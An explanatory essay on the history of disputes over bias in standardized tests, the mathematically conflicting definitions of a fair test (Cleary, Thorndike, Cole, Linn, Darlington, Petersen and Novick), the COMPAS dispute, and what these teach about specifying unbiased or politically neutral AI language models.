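# What disputes over bias in standardized tests teach about specifying an unbiased AI system

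## What do an ability test and an AI model have in common when each is called biased?

Schools, colleges and employers use ability tests to estimate what a person can do, and often to decide who gets a place or a job. Since the 1960s, American psychologists, courts and legislatures have argued over whether these tests are biased against some groups, especially Black Americans. The argument produced exact definitions of an unbiased test, several of which conflict. There is now a similar argument about AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Governments and AI companies require or promise models that are unbiased or politically neutral, so someone has to define those terms.

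### Tests and scores

A test is standardized when everyone takes it under the same rules. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a nonprofit that develops tests, lists what must stay constant, including the content, the format and conditions such as timing and calculator use. Standardized tests don't have to be multiple choice. *Exploring the Various Interpretations of “Test Bias”* (Warne, Yoon and Price, 2014) gives the example of licensing exams in which architects or physicians perform a task under uniform constraints. Most disputes about bias concern tests with high stakes, including IQ tests and the exams that help decide who finishes high school, gets into college or is hired.

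The SAT is the best-known American admissions test. About 8,000 high school students took the first one on June 23, 1926 (Pew Research Center, *For the 100th anniversary of the SAT*, 2026). More than 1.95 million students in the class of 2026 took it (College Board, *As the SAT Turns 100*, 2026). The College Board, which owns the test, scores the reading and writing section and the mathematics section from 200 to 800 each. Colleges use the scores to judge who is likely to do well in their courses. Some states give the SAT to every eleventh-grader to hold schools to account (College Board, *2025 Total Group SAT Suite of Assessments Annual Report*, 2025). The University of California dropped the test from admissions in 2020, but Zinshteyn reports in *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* (2026) that professors there want it back because they find students unprepared for college-level work.

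An IQ test measures something broader. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education, a professional body for testing specialists, defines an intelligence test as a measure of a person's cognitive functioning based on a recognized theory of intelligence. Psychologists use IQ tests to help diagnose intellectual disability, and schools use them to choose children for gifted programs or special education.

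To introduce the remaining terms, suppose a college gives a mathematics test to 200 students, 100 from city schools and 100 from rural schools, and for one year admits all of them to see how each one does. The score is a student's result on the test. To keep the arithmetic easy, let every score be either high or low. The college wants to predict who will pass first-year mathematics. Testing specialists call this kind of later outcome the criterion.

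| | City students | Rural students |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 75, of whom 60 pass | 50, of whom 40 pass |
| Low score | 25, of whom 5 pass | 50, of whom 10 pass |
| All | 100, of whom 65 pass | 100, of whom 50 pass |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually succeed on the criterion, here 65% for the city students and 50% for the rural ones. A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result. If the students took a second version of the test next week and had learned nothing in between, a reliable test would sort nearly all of them the same way.

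Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular use or interpretation of a score. The table gives good evidence for using the scores to predict who passes, since 80% of high scorers pass and only 20% of low scorers do. The same scores, however reliable, might be worthless for predicting grades in history. According to ETS, scores can be highly valid for one purpose and much less valid for another, and no single statistic measures validity.

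Real tests predict much less accurately than this one. Warne and colleagues put the correlation between SAT or ACT scores and college grades at about 0.4, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring 0.4 gives 0.16, so the scores account for about 16% of the variation in grades. These figures are somewhat too low, because colleges reject many low scorers and researchers never see what grades those students would have earned.

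### Language models, specifications and audits

A language model takes in text and produces text that continues it. Its behavior depends on a very large set of numbers. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word fragment in passages from an enormous body of writing, and after each prediction the training program adjusts the numbers to make the correct fragment more probable. After this stage, the model can continue almost any kind of text, such as a campaign speech or a parody of one. Developers then train it toward the answers they prefer by having people or other AI models compare or grade its answers, and then making the higher-rated kind more likely.

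A specification is a written statement of how an AI model should behave. It may be part of a law, a contract or a developer's own document. It might require the model to describe each side of a policy dispute in terms that side would accept. Developers can turn this requirement into instructions telling raters which answers to prefer, sample answers for training, or text that the model receives before every user's request. Unlike an ordinary line of code, these methods only change how likely different answers are, so the finished model may meet the requirement on abortion but not on gun control. The same question can also get different answers on different days, because the program usually picks each fragment of an answer partly at random.

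A specification alone is weak evidence of how a model behaves, so people run audits, which systematically test a system against a stated standard. One old design, from research on discrimination, changes a single detail and holds everything else fixed. *A broader view of discrimination*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness in machine learning, outlines how an auditor could vary an Uber driver's name to see whether riders treat women drivers differently.

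The chapter also discusses a pay gap that this audit would miss, because changing the name on a profile would not reveal the gap or its causes. In a study partly by current and former Uber employees, women who drove for the company earned 7% less per active hour than men. The study attributed the whole gap to where people drove, how much experience they had and how fast they drove.

### Three complaints that share a word

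Someone who calls a test biased may mean that groups score differently on it, that its scores give wrong predictions about one group, or that people use its scores unjustly. Warne and colleagues count five meanings in the literature. The other two concern individual questions and the statistical structure of the whole test.

Most people notice differences in average score. In the invented college, 75 city students score high, but only 50 rural students do. Warne and colleagues report that on many real American tests, Asian American students average higher than white students, who average higher than Hispanic and Black students. The gap between Black and white examinees has appeared in every generation since modern testing began in the United States.

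Critics often treat a gap in average scores between groups as proof of bias, but almost all testing specialists reject that inference. *The Many Definitions of Test Bias*, a 1977 ETS report, already listed it among the common misinterpretations of scores. Warne and colleagues defend the specialists' position with a thought experiment. If medical interns, who work 80 hours a week, and tenured professors took a test of job satisfaction, the professors should score higher, and anyone would doubt the test if they did not. NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019), a reply to people who wanted the University of California to stop using admissions tests, accepts that a gap calls for closer scrutiny. But it compares criticizing a test for reflecting unequal schooling to "blaming a thermometer for global warming."

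The argument shows that a test can be accurate despite a gap in scores, but not that any particular test is accurate. The comparison with a thermometer assumes that the instrument works, which is what a critic would dispute.

People make the same complaint about AI systems. An employer's screening model may give men higher average ratings than women, or a chatbot may agree with one party's positions more often than another's across a long questionnaire. As with tests, someone still has to find out what caused the difference. If the questionnaire mixes questions of fact with questions of value, a model could produce such a gap just by getting the facts right.

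The table contains no wrong predictions, because a high score goes with an 80% chance of passing in both groups. If 45 of the 50 rural high scorers passed instead of 40, a college that pooled all 125 high scorers would expect 84% of them to pass. That would be too high for the city students (80%) and too low for the rural ones (90%), so anyone who relied on the score would underrate rural applicants. NCME calls such systematic over- or underprediction for a group predictive bias.

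Data can confirm or refute this complaint once everyone accepts the criterion. The SAT data surprised many critics. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019), a history of test fairness by two Google researchers, recounts that the psychologist T. Anne Cleary compared scores with college grades at three institutions in the 1960s and found little sign of predictive bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicts higher grades for Black students than they go on to earn. Hutchinson and Mitchell caution that the grades may themselves be biased, and more so than the test.

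*A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* describes a similar bias in AI, where a model gives members of different groups different scores for a trait such as personality although their true levels are the same. However, the college compared students with equal scores, whereas the framework compares people with equal true levels, and a system can pass one comparison and fail the other. The closest equivalent in a chatbot would be getting one party's record or arguments wrong more often than the other's.

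People can object to how a test is used even when its scores predict accurately. If the college in the original table admitted only high scorers, it would take 75 city students and 50 rural ones. It would turn away 10 rural students who would have passed, compared with 5 from the city. A critic might add that the rural schools had no advanced mathematics teacher. The scores are as accurate as before, and the critic is objecting to what the college does with them.

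Much of the historical anger was about unequal consequences. In a petition that Hutchinson and Mitchell quote, the Association of Black Psychologists, which formed in 1968, demanded a halt to tests that served to "maintain and justify the practice of systematically denying economic opportunities." Warne and colleagues decline to call unequal consequences bias. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it doesn't resolve the grievance. Defenders of testing had a better reply when they compared tests with the alternatives. A college without tests has to choose students some other way, and they feared that interviews would let in more subjective bias. Another alternative, the admissions essay, goes back to covert attempts by Ivy League universities to limit the number of Jewish students, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell.

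An employer can likewise use an accurate screening model unjustly, and a public agency can do the same with an even-handed chatbot. If the agency made the chatbot the only way to ask about voting rules, people without internet access would have a complaint that no one could detect by auditing its answers.

Whether bias lies in the test or in its use also affects who should answer for it. Cleary located it in the test, while several later researchers located it in the use. Hutchinson and Mitchell connect her choice with her employer, ETS, since a company that builds a test cannot always know in advance who will take it or how many places a college will have to fill. The developer of a general-purpose language model is in much the same position, but with far more uses to consider.

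### How far the correspondence goes

Hutchinson and Mitchell match the parts of a test to the parts of a model. A test question corresponds to an input of the model (a "feature"), such as a loan applicant's income, and a person's answer corresponds to the value of that input for that person. The test score corresponds to the model's output, and the criterion corresponds to the target variable, which is what the model is supposed to predict. Scoring a test usually means adding up points, perhaps with weights, and that sum is already a simple statistical model, so much of the mathematics carries over directly. For example, a fairness rule that the testing researcher Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 reappeared in machine learning in 2016 under the name "equality of opportunity."

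The scheme simplifies the testing side. Before any answers are added up, someone has decided what to measure, which questions to ask and how to score a blank. Until 2016, the SAT deducted a fraction of a point for each wrong answer. A student who could rule out a choice or two but disliked guessing tended to score lower than a bolder student who knew no more. Comparing inputs with outputs would not reveal this disadvantage.

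A larger difficulty is that the comparison concerns models that classify people, for example by whether they will repay a loan or commit another crime, and it is harder to extend to political neutrality in a chatbot. A chatbot that explains a tax bill is not classifying anyone, and its answer can favor a party or viewpoint as well as a group of people. No later event shows whether the explanation was neutral in the way that repayment shows whether a lender's prediction was right.

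An AI model can be either the test or the test-taker. When a lender's model rates applicants, the model is the test and the applicants are the test-takers. When an auditor puts political questions to a chatbot, the chatbot is the test-taker, and the auditor's questions and scoring rules are the test. A finding of bias may then be due to the chatbot or to the audit, so the audit's scores need evidence of reliability and validity, as any test's scores do.

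### A short timeline

Research on test fairness is about as old as American civil rights law. Geisinger's *The History of Bias Assessment in Educational and Psychological Testing* dates the real beginning of this research to the early 1960s.

- 1964: Congress passes the Civil Rights Act. Title VI bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, including those of universities. Title VII bars employers from discriminating on the same grounds and on religion and sex. Employment tests come under public scrutiny at once.
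- 1966 to 1976: Starting with Cleary, researchers set out more than a dozen formal definitions of a fair test or a fair use of one. The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devotes its whole March 1976 issue to the subject, and then work on such definitions all but stops.
- 1991: A new Civil Rights Act bans within-group scoring of employment tests, the practice of reporting a person's rank among members of the same ethnic group. The US Employment Service had adopted it in 1981 without public debate.
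- 2025: In July President Trump signs an executive order that makes political neutrality a condition for the language models that federal agencies buy.

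## What did testing experts mean by an unbiased test, and why do their definitions conflict?

After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American testing researchers tried to define an unbiased test precisely enough that anyone with the right data could check whether a test met the definition. Some of their definitions concern the predictions people make from scores, while others concern which applicants are selected. The same test, used the same way, can satisfy several of these definitions and violate the rest.

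In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants to a college. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would succeed there. The groups differ only in how many high scorers they have, 60 in A and 20 in B. The college accepts every high scorer and nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (high scorers) | 60, of whom 48 succeed | 20, of whom 16 succeed |
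| Rejected (low scorers) | 40, of whom 8 would have succeeded | 80, of whom 16 would have succeeded |
| All applicants | 100, of whom 56 would succeed | 100, of whom 32 would succeed |

The base rates are therefore 56% and 32%. No real college can observe the middle row, so researchers have to estimate it.

Symbols make the definitions easier to compare. Let G be an applicant's group and R their score. Let Y be the criterion, which is 1 if the applicant would succeed and 0 if they would fail. Let D be 1 if the college accepts them and 0 if it doesn't. A vertical bar means "among" or "given", so Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1) is the share of accepted applicants who succeed.

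### Equal chances and accurate predictions

In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in hiring as giving people with equal probabilities of success on the job unequal probabilities of being hired. If π is a person's probability of success, fairness requires that Pr(D = 1 | π, G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | π, G = B) for every value of π. The invented college meets this requirement, as long as the score is the best available guide to π, because it admits everyone with an 80% chance of success and rejects everyone with a 20% chance.

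The weakness is that nobody can observe π, the probability of success, and Hutchinson and Mitchell note that Guion knew this. An applicant succeeds or fails only once, so the college has to infer the 80% from how similar people did, and it has to decide who counts as similar. If school grades showed that some of the low scorers also had an 80% chance, the college would be rejecting them while accepting others whose prospects were no better.

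In 1971, Einhorn and Bass turned the idea into a hiring rule. An employer chooses a minimum chance of success, say 70%, and sets each group's cutoff at the score where an applicant has exactly that chance. In symbols, Pr(Y = 1 | R = cutoff for g, G = g) must be the same for every group g, where Y = 1 means the applicant succeeds, R is the test score, and G is the applicant's group.

Cleary, who published in the same year as Guion, focused more on the test than on the decision. Her definition uses a single regression line, fitted to everyone, that gives the predicted criterion for each score. The test is biased for a group if its predictions are consistently too high or too low for that group's members. It is unbiased when E(Y | R = r, G = g) = E(Y | R = r) at every score r, where E is the average. In the example, the common prediction of 80% for high scorers and 20% for low scorers is correct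 in both groups, so the test is unbiased by her definition.

Cleary added that the word "unfair" fits best when the prediction is too low, since that is the error that costs a group places.

### Cleary's three colleges

Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, investigated whether the SAT predicts Black students' academic success. Clark and Plotkin had suggested in 1963 that it might not, based on a study of Black students who applied for aid to enter interracial colleges between 1952 and 1956. Cleary suspected that this result was a statistical artifact. Clark and Plotkin had full information only for a highly selected group, and when everyone in a sample has similar scores, the scores can't predict much. They had also given grades from every college the same weight.

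To do better, she needed Black and white students at the same college, in numbers large enough to compare. Administrators and faculty tended to overestimate how many Black students they had, and a count showed that some colleges had too few for the analysis. She ended up with three institutions, two in the East and one in the Southwest. Most colleges kept no record of race. At the first eastern college, two people independently judged students' race from identification photographs, and a third judged the cases where they disagreed. Students on whom they could not agree were counted as white. A list from the NAACP, the civil rights organization, served as a check.

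At that college she compared all the Black students with two samples of white students, one random and one matched to the Black students on curriculum and class year. The matching was meant to account for differences in grades that came from the courses students took. She tested whether the regression of college grades on SAT scores was the same in each group, adding high school rank where she could get it.

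At the two eastern colleges, Cleary found no significant difference between the lines. At the southwestern college she did find one, and the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. By her definition, the SAT was slightly biased in favor of Black students there. She declined to generalize because the three colleges did not represent the full range of American colleges. The second eastern college had only 148 Black students among about 10,000, so she could easily have missed a modest difference between the lines there.

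Cleary's study became a model for others. Temp (1971), in *Test Bias*, extended the comparison to 13 integrated institutions and looked especially for the pattern critics feared most, in which formulas suited to white students would underpredict Black students' grades. Cole's *Bias in Selection*, a 1972 report for the American College Testing Program, examined both studies and one from the University of Illinois, and called that pattern very rare. The later, larger studies in which the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades agree with Cleary's result at the southwestern college.

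A test that measures two groups equally well can still overpredict one group's grades, and so fail Cleary's definition, just because its scores are somewhat unreliable. Any unreliable score is partly luck, so the best estimate of a person's true level lies between the score and the average of that person's group. Suppose two groups' average scores are 100 points apart, and luck makes up a tenth of the variation in scores within each group. Among people with identical scores, true levels will then average 10 points higher in the higher-scoring group. If grades depend only on true level, a single line fitted to everyone will predict grades that are too high for the lower-scoring group. The regression lines alone can't show how much of the SAT's overprediction arises this way.

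### Rules about who gets in

The psychologist Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that accurate prediction was not enough. He judged fairness by how the scores were used, and proposed that a college should accept members of each group in proportion to how many of them would succeed. The ratio of the acceptance rate to the success rate, Pr(D = 1 | G = g) / Pr(Y = 1 | G = g), must then be the same for every group. The invented college accepts 60 people from group A, which has 56 who would succeed, for a ratio of 1.07. It accepts 20 from group B, which has 32 who would succeed, for a ratio of 0.63. By Thorndike's rule the college treats B unfairly, even though its predictions are correct.

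Thorndike's rule compares only totals, so a college could satisfy it by drawing 56 names from A and 32 from B at random. Cole described her rule as a refinement. It requires that applicants who would succeed have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group, so that Pr(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) is the same for every g. The college in the example breaks this rule because it accepts 48 of the 56 applicants in A who would succeed, or 86%, but only 16 of the 32 in B, or 50%.

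Linn (1973), in *Fair Test Use in Selection*, reversed the condition and compared the groups' success rates among admitted applicants, Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = g). The college meets this rule because 80% of admitted applicants in both groups succeed. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Linn described the rule without recommending it.

Some of the testing literature confuses Linn's rule with the one from Einhorn and Bass. Einhorn and Bass compare the groups' chances of success right at the cutoff, whereas Linn compares the average success of everyone accepted. The rules agree when there are only two scores. Suppose instead that half of A's accepted applicants had a 90% chance of success and half had 70%, while everyone accepted from B had 70%. The chance at the cutoff would be 70% in both groups, but success among the accepted would be 80% in A and 70% in B. So even a college with perfectly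 accurate predictions and one cutoff for everyone may fail Linn's rule, because one group has a larger share of its accepted applicants far above the cutoff.

Petersen and Novick completed the set of definitions in 1976 by adding the corresponding rules for people who would fail and people the college rejects. They paired these with the earlier rules but endorsed neither pair. One pair uses Cole's rule and also requires that would-be failures be rejected at the same rate in every group, so that Pr(D = 0 | Y = 0, G = g) is constant. The other uses Linn's rule and also requires that the rejected applicants who would have failed make up the same share of all rejected applicants in every group, so that Pr(Y = 0 | D = 0, G = g) is constant.

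The oldest idea of all is simply that the selection rate, Pr(D = 1 | G = g), should be equal. Applied to the invented college, the rules give this:

| What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at each score (Cleary) | 80% high, 20% low | 80% high, 20% low | Yes |
| Success among the accepted (Linn) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Failure among the rejected | 80% | 80% | Yes |
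| Accepted per would-be success (Thorndike) | 1.07 | 0.63 | No |
| Acceptance among would-be successes (Cole) | 86% | 50% | No |
| Rejection among would-be failures | 73% | 94% | No |
| Selection rate | 60% | 20% | No |

Most of these figures depend on where the college sets the pass mark, the level of performance that counts as success. With the usual assumptions about how scores and performance are distributed, *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* proves that a suitable pass mark can make any gap in selection rates satisfy Thorndike's rule, because the ratio between two groups' base rates changes with the pass mark. Suppose performance in each group follows a bell-shaped distribution and the averages are one standard deviation apart. If the pass mark is the higher group's average, 50% of that group and 16% of the other would succeed, a ratio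 of about three to one. If the pass mark is two standard deviations lower, the figures become 98% and 84%, which are nearly equal. A college that chooses the pass mark after seeing its selection rates can therefore always satisfy the rule.

### Why the rules conflict

The people who both get in and succeed can be counted in two ways. One can start with everyone accepted and keep those who succeed, or start with everyone who would succeed and keep those accepted. The count is the same either way, so for each group

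selection rate × success among the accepted = base rate × acceptance among the successful.

For A this is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.56 × 0.86 = 0.48. For B it is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.16. Dividing both sides by the base rate and by success among the accepted gives another version:

selection rate ÷ base rate = acceptance among the successful ÷ success among the accepted.

The left side is Thorndike's quantity, and the right side is Cole's divided by Linn's. If any two of the three are equal across groups, the third must be too. In the example, Linn's quantity is equal across groups and Thorndike's is not, so Cole's cannot be.

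The college in the example can satisfy both Cole's and Linn's definitions even though base rates differ. If it accepts all 20 high scorers from B as before, but only 35 of A's 60 high scorers, chosen by lottery, then 28 of those 35 succeed. Success among the accepted is 80% in both groups, which satisfies Linn's definition. Acceptance among the would-be successes is 28 out of 56 in A and 16 out of 32 in B, both 50%, which satisfies Cole's. Thorndike's ratio is also equal, at 0.63 in both groups, and Cleary's definition still holds because the scores haven't changed.

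But the college now turns away 25 members of A with an 80% chance of success while accepting every member of B with the same chance, which is what Guion called unfair discrimination. Petersen and Novick's mirror-image definitions also fail, because 43% of the people rejected from A would have succeeded, compared with 20% of those rejected from B.

A college that won't turn high scorers away can keep all 60 from A and accept low scorers from B as well. To satisfy Thorndike's rule, it would need about 14 of them, which would lower the success rate among B's accepted applicants to 55%. To satisfy Cole's, it would need about 57, which would lower the rate to 36%. Either way, the college violates Linn's rule and accepts low scorers from B while rejecting people from A with the same chance of success.

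When base rates differ, then, the exact conflicts are these:

- Thorndike's rule and equal selection rates can never hold together, since the same selection rate divided by different base rates gives different ratios.
- Equal selection rates, Cole's rule and Linn's rule can't all hold. Any two of them can.
- Petersen and Novick's two pairs can't both hold unless the college makes no mistakes at all.
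- The pair built on Linn's rule can't hold together with equal selection rates. If the accepted succeed at one rate in both groups, the rejected succeed at one rate in both groups, and the two groups have the same mix of accepted and rejected, their base rates must be the same.
- The pair built on Cole's rule can hold together with equal selection rates only if acceptance has nothing to do with success, as in a lottery open to all.

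The conflict between the two pairs is the one that became famous. Suppose a different procedure accepts three-quarters of the people who would succeed and a quarter of those who would fail in each group. It satisfies the pair built on Cole's rule. It accepts 42 people from A who succeed and 11 who fail. From B it accepts 24 who succeed and 17 who fail, because B has fewer people who would succeed and more who would fail. Success among the accepted is therefore 79% in A and 59% in B. When groups differ in this way, equal error rates leave accepted people with a different chance of success in each group.

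This procedure is possible with base rates of 56% and 32%. Petersen and Novick, however, argued that accepting would-be successes at equal rates across groups, while also rejecting would-be failures at equal rates, would require equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell identify this as a flaw in their reasoning.

Thorndike wrote that fairness based on individuals' predicted scores and fairness based on the outcomes of groups "will always be in conflict." There are two exceptions. If the groups have equal base rates, all of the rules can hold at once, though they won't necessarily. If the test is perfect, the college would accept only the 56 people in A and the 32 in B who would succeed, and every rule in the table would hold except equal selection rates. Better tests bring most of the definitions closer together, but they leave the gap in selection rates as large as the gap in base rates.

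The Federal Aviation Administration was screening trainee air traffic controllers, so it had a practical reason to know how the rules behave when there is no real difference between groups. *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, a report from its medical institute, simulated 100 samples of 1,000 people from one population and labeled 100 people in each sample as the minority. On average, all three rules (Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's, though the report credits the last two to other researchers) correctly showed no difference between the groups. In single samples, however, chance alone could make one group's figure as much as a fifth higher than the other's, so an employer with 100 minority applicants could break any of the three rules by accident.

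### How far apart the answers are

Cole worked through cases closer to what studies had found than the example with two possible scores. In these cases, scores and grades follow bell curves. In one, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. Both groups have the same regression line, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition, but the minority group has lower average scores. About 31% of minority applicants would succeed, compared with 50% of majority applicants.

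Choosing the applicants with the highest predicted grades admits 4.5% of minority applicants and 23.9% of majority applicants. Thorndike's rule admits 13.3% and 21.6%, and Cole's admits 16.4% and about 21%. Cole's rule therefore admits more than three times as many minority students as choosing by predicted grades, with the same test, applicants and number of places.

The rules diverge further when the test predicts poorly for one group. A weak predictor pulls the members' predicted grades toward the group's average, so hardly any of them look outstanding. If the college accepts the applicants with the highest predicted grades, the group loses places. In another of Cole's cases it loses all of them, although about 16% of its members could succeed. Under her own rule, a college that can't tell which members of a group will succeed has to accept more of them to give the able ones an equal chance.

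This would be a serious objection if many more students then failed. In Cole's five cases, the overall success rate of accepted students changed fairly little. The largest drop was from 88% under Einhorn and Bass's rule to 81% under Cole's. But these cases were hypothetical, and in all of them the majority group was four times the size of the minority group, which keeps the overall rate from changing much.

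### Darlington's four correlations

Richard Darlington had found the conflict in a different form in 1971. Cleary wrote about regression lines and Thorndike about proportions, which made their definitions hard to compare. Darlington translated both into correlations. Let r(G,Y) be the correlation between group and criterion, r(R,Y) the correlation between score and criterion, and r(G,R) the correlation between group and score. How large may r(G,R) be in a fair test? Darlington wrote down four answers:

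1. r(G,R) = r(G,Y) / r(R,Y), which restates Cleary's definition.
2. r(G,R) = r(G,Y), which restates Thorndike's.
3. r(G,R) = r(G,Y) × r(R,Y), which means that group has no remaining relation to the score among people with the same criterion performance. Cole points out that her rule satisfies this condition.
4. r(G,R) = 0, which means that group and score are unrelated.

Suppose group and criterion correlate at 0.2. The permitted correlation between group and score then depends on how well the test predicts:

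| Definition | Score and criterion correlate at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cleary) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 (Thorndike) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the criterion, somewhat higher than the SAT's correlation with college grades, the four definitions require correlations between group and test score of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A test could satisfy only one of them. The first three definitions agree only if the test predicts the criterion perfectly or if group and criterion are unrelated. The same two exceptions applied to the definitions based on proportions.

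The table also shows that Cleary's definition, oddly, lets an unbiased test's scores differ more strongly by group the worse the test predicts. If score and criterion correlated at only 0.1, the formula would require a correlation of 2 between group and score. No correlation can exceed 1, so no test that predicted this poorly could be fair by Cleary's definition. Under the third definition, a weak test has to be nearly unrelated to group.

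At the invented college, group and criterion correlate at 0.24, and score and criterion at 0.59. The same formulas then give four permitted values for the correlation between group and score: 0.41, 0.24, 0.14 and 0. The actual correlation is 0.41, so the test meets the first definition and fails the other three.

Hutchinson and Mitchell caution that these translations are exact only when the quantities follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. Darlington's second value is always the geometric mean of the first and third, so it lies between them. But he warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody." He rejected all four definitions and proposed that institutions state openly how much they value admitting members of a particular group.

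### The same conflict in machine learning

Forty years later, computer scientists who wanted fair prediction models wrote down many of the same conditions. They usually sort them under three headings. Independence means that the decision is unrelated to group. Separation means that it is unrelated to group among people with the same outcome. Sufficiency means that the outcome is unrelated to group among people with the same decision or score. Hutchinson and Mitchell match them to the testing definitions as follows:

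| Testing definition | Machine-learning counterpart | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Petersen and Novick, pair built on Cole's rule | Separation, also called equalized odds | Identical |
| Cole | Equality of opportunity | Identical; one half of separation |
| Petersen and Novick, pair built on Linn's rule | Sufficiency | Identical |
| Linn | Predictive parity | Identical; one half of sufficiency |
| Cleary, holding for every group | Sufficiency | Equivalent if score and criterion follow a joint bell curve |
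| Darlington's third | Separation | Equivalent under a joint bell curve |
| Darlington's fourth | Independence, also called demographic parity | Equivalent under a joint bell curve |
| Thorndike | None | |

One sentence in their paper lists the pair built on Cole's rule as sufficiency. This is a mistake, since the formula beside it and the paper's summary table both give separation.

Cleary's row has a condition because her definition concerns average performance at each score, while sufficiency concerns the whole distribution of performance. Two groups could earn the same average grade at a given score even if one group's grades varied much more. When the criterion is success or failure, as in the invented college, the success rate determines the whole distribution, so the two definitions agree.

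The conflict became public in 2016 in a dispute over COMPAS, a Northpointe program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica examined the scores of several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica called the program biased against Black people. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of the Black defendants with that rating reoffended, as did 59% of the white defendants.

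In testing terms, ProPublica was checking separation and Northpointe was checking Linn's rule. Both could be right about the numbers because the base rates differed. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending. Hutchinson and Mitchell found the same disagreement in a 1976 paper by Sawyer and colleagues, who wrote that choosing people by their predicted success does not give equal selection for equal success, and vice versa.

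Two mathematical papers followed within months. In one, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan studied risk scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. They set three conditions: a score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group, people who go on to reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who don't. They proved that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

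Alexandra Chouldechova derived a formula for yes-or-no ratings. Let b be a group's base rate, p the share of people with the rating who go on to the predicted outcome (Linn's quantity), and t the share of people with that outcome who had the rating (Cole's quantity). Then f, the share of people without the outcome who wrongly had the rating, is

f = b/(1 − b) × (1 − p)/p × t.

For the invented college, this means that 27% of would-be failures in A and 6% in B get in. If p and t are the same in two groups but b differs, f must also differ, unless the rating is correct for everyone who receives it.

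In both the college and the courtroom, the group with the higher base rate gets more undeserved positive ratings. This helps the group at the college, where the rating gets people accepted, but hurts it in the courtroom, where the rating labels people "higher risk". Northpointe could have made false alarms equally common for Black and white defendants, but only by letting "higher risk" mean a different chance of reoffending for each group, or by missing more of the Black defendants who would reoffend.

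## Why did evidence not settle which definition of fairness to use?

Researchers can find out whether a test overpredicts one group's grades, but they cannot determine from grades whether a college should correct for the error, or how many able applicants it may turn away to keep its failure rate low. By the mid-1970s, several testing researchers had concluded that the definitions of fairness conflicted partly because their proponents held different views of justice. The dispute over the SAT at the University of California supports their conclusion. The faculty gathered a great deal of evidence about the test and recommended keeping it for the time being. The university's governing board read the evidence and voted to drop the test.

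### Three positions on justice

In 1976 the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt described three ethical positions on selection and argued that they were incompatible. An unqualified individualist gives each place to the applicant with the best predicted performance, and uses any information that improves the prediction, including race or sex. A qualified individualist has the same aim but refuses to use race or sex as a predictor, even if this makes the predictions less accurate. A supporter of quotas believes each group has a right to a share of the places that matches, for example, its share of the population or of the applicants.

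The definitions proposed by Guion, Cleary, and Einhorn and Bass fit unqualified individualism best, because they concern accurate predictions and equal treatment of people with equal prospects. If one regression line is wrong for some group, the obvious remedy is to use a separate line for each group, which makes group membership a predictor. Equal selection rates are the simplest kind of quota. Hunter and Schmidt also counted Thorndike's rule as a quota, because it gives each group places in proportion to how many of its members would succeed.

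Cole's rule is harder to classify. It too can require different cutoffs for different groups, but Cole defended it on behalf of individual applicants who would succeed. She could reasonably deny that it was a quota. Qualified individualism has no definition of its own. Its supporters must use the same regression line for everyone, and if Cleary's check shows that the line is wrong for one group, they can only look for a better test or an additional predictor.

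Suppose a white and a Black applicant have the same SAT score and compete for one place. A regression line fitted to everyone predicts a grade average of 2.5 for both, but separate lines predict 2.6 for the white applicant and 2.3 for the Black applicant, similar to the pattern at the southwestern college Cleary studied. An unqualified individualist admits the white applicant. A qualified individualist treats the two as tied and looks for another way to choose between them. A supporter of quotas first asks how many places each group already has. All three can accept the same regression lines, so a larger sample would not resolve their disagreement.

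Evidence about why the lines differed might settle part of the dispute. If they differed only because the two groups had taken different mathematics courses in high school, the college could add those courses to its formula, and both kinds of individualist would then make the same choice. Hunter and Schmidt therefore argued that nobody could define the fair use of a test without studying the causes of the differences. But even a complete causal account wouldn't persuade supporters of quotas, because their position doesn't depend on who has the best prospects.

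### Putting a value on each outcome

Petersen and Novick thought that the search for a purely statistical definition had hidden the real decision. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that Petersen and Novick argued that group parity rules could permit the discrimination they were meant to correct. They proposed that an institution state how much it values each possible outcome, which economists call the outcome's utility, and then choose the applicants with the highest expected utility.

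In a simplified version, rejecting an applicant has a value of 0, accepting someone who succeeds has a value of S, and accepting someone who fails has a cost of C. If p is the applicant's probability of success, the expected value of accepting them is

p × S − (1 − p) × C.

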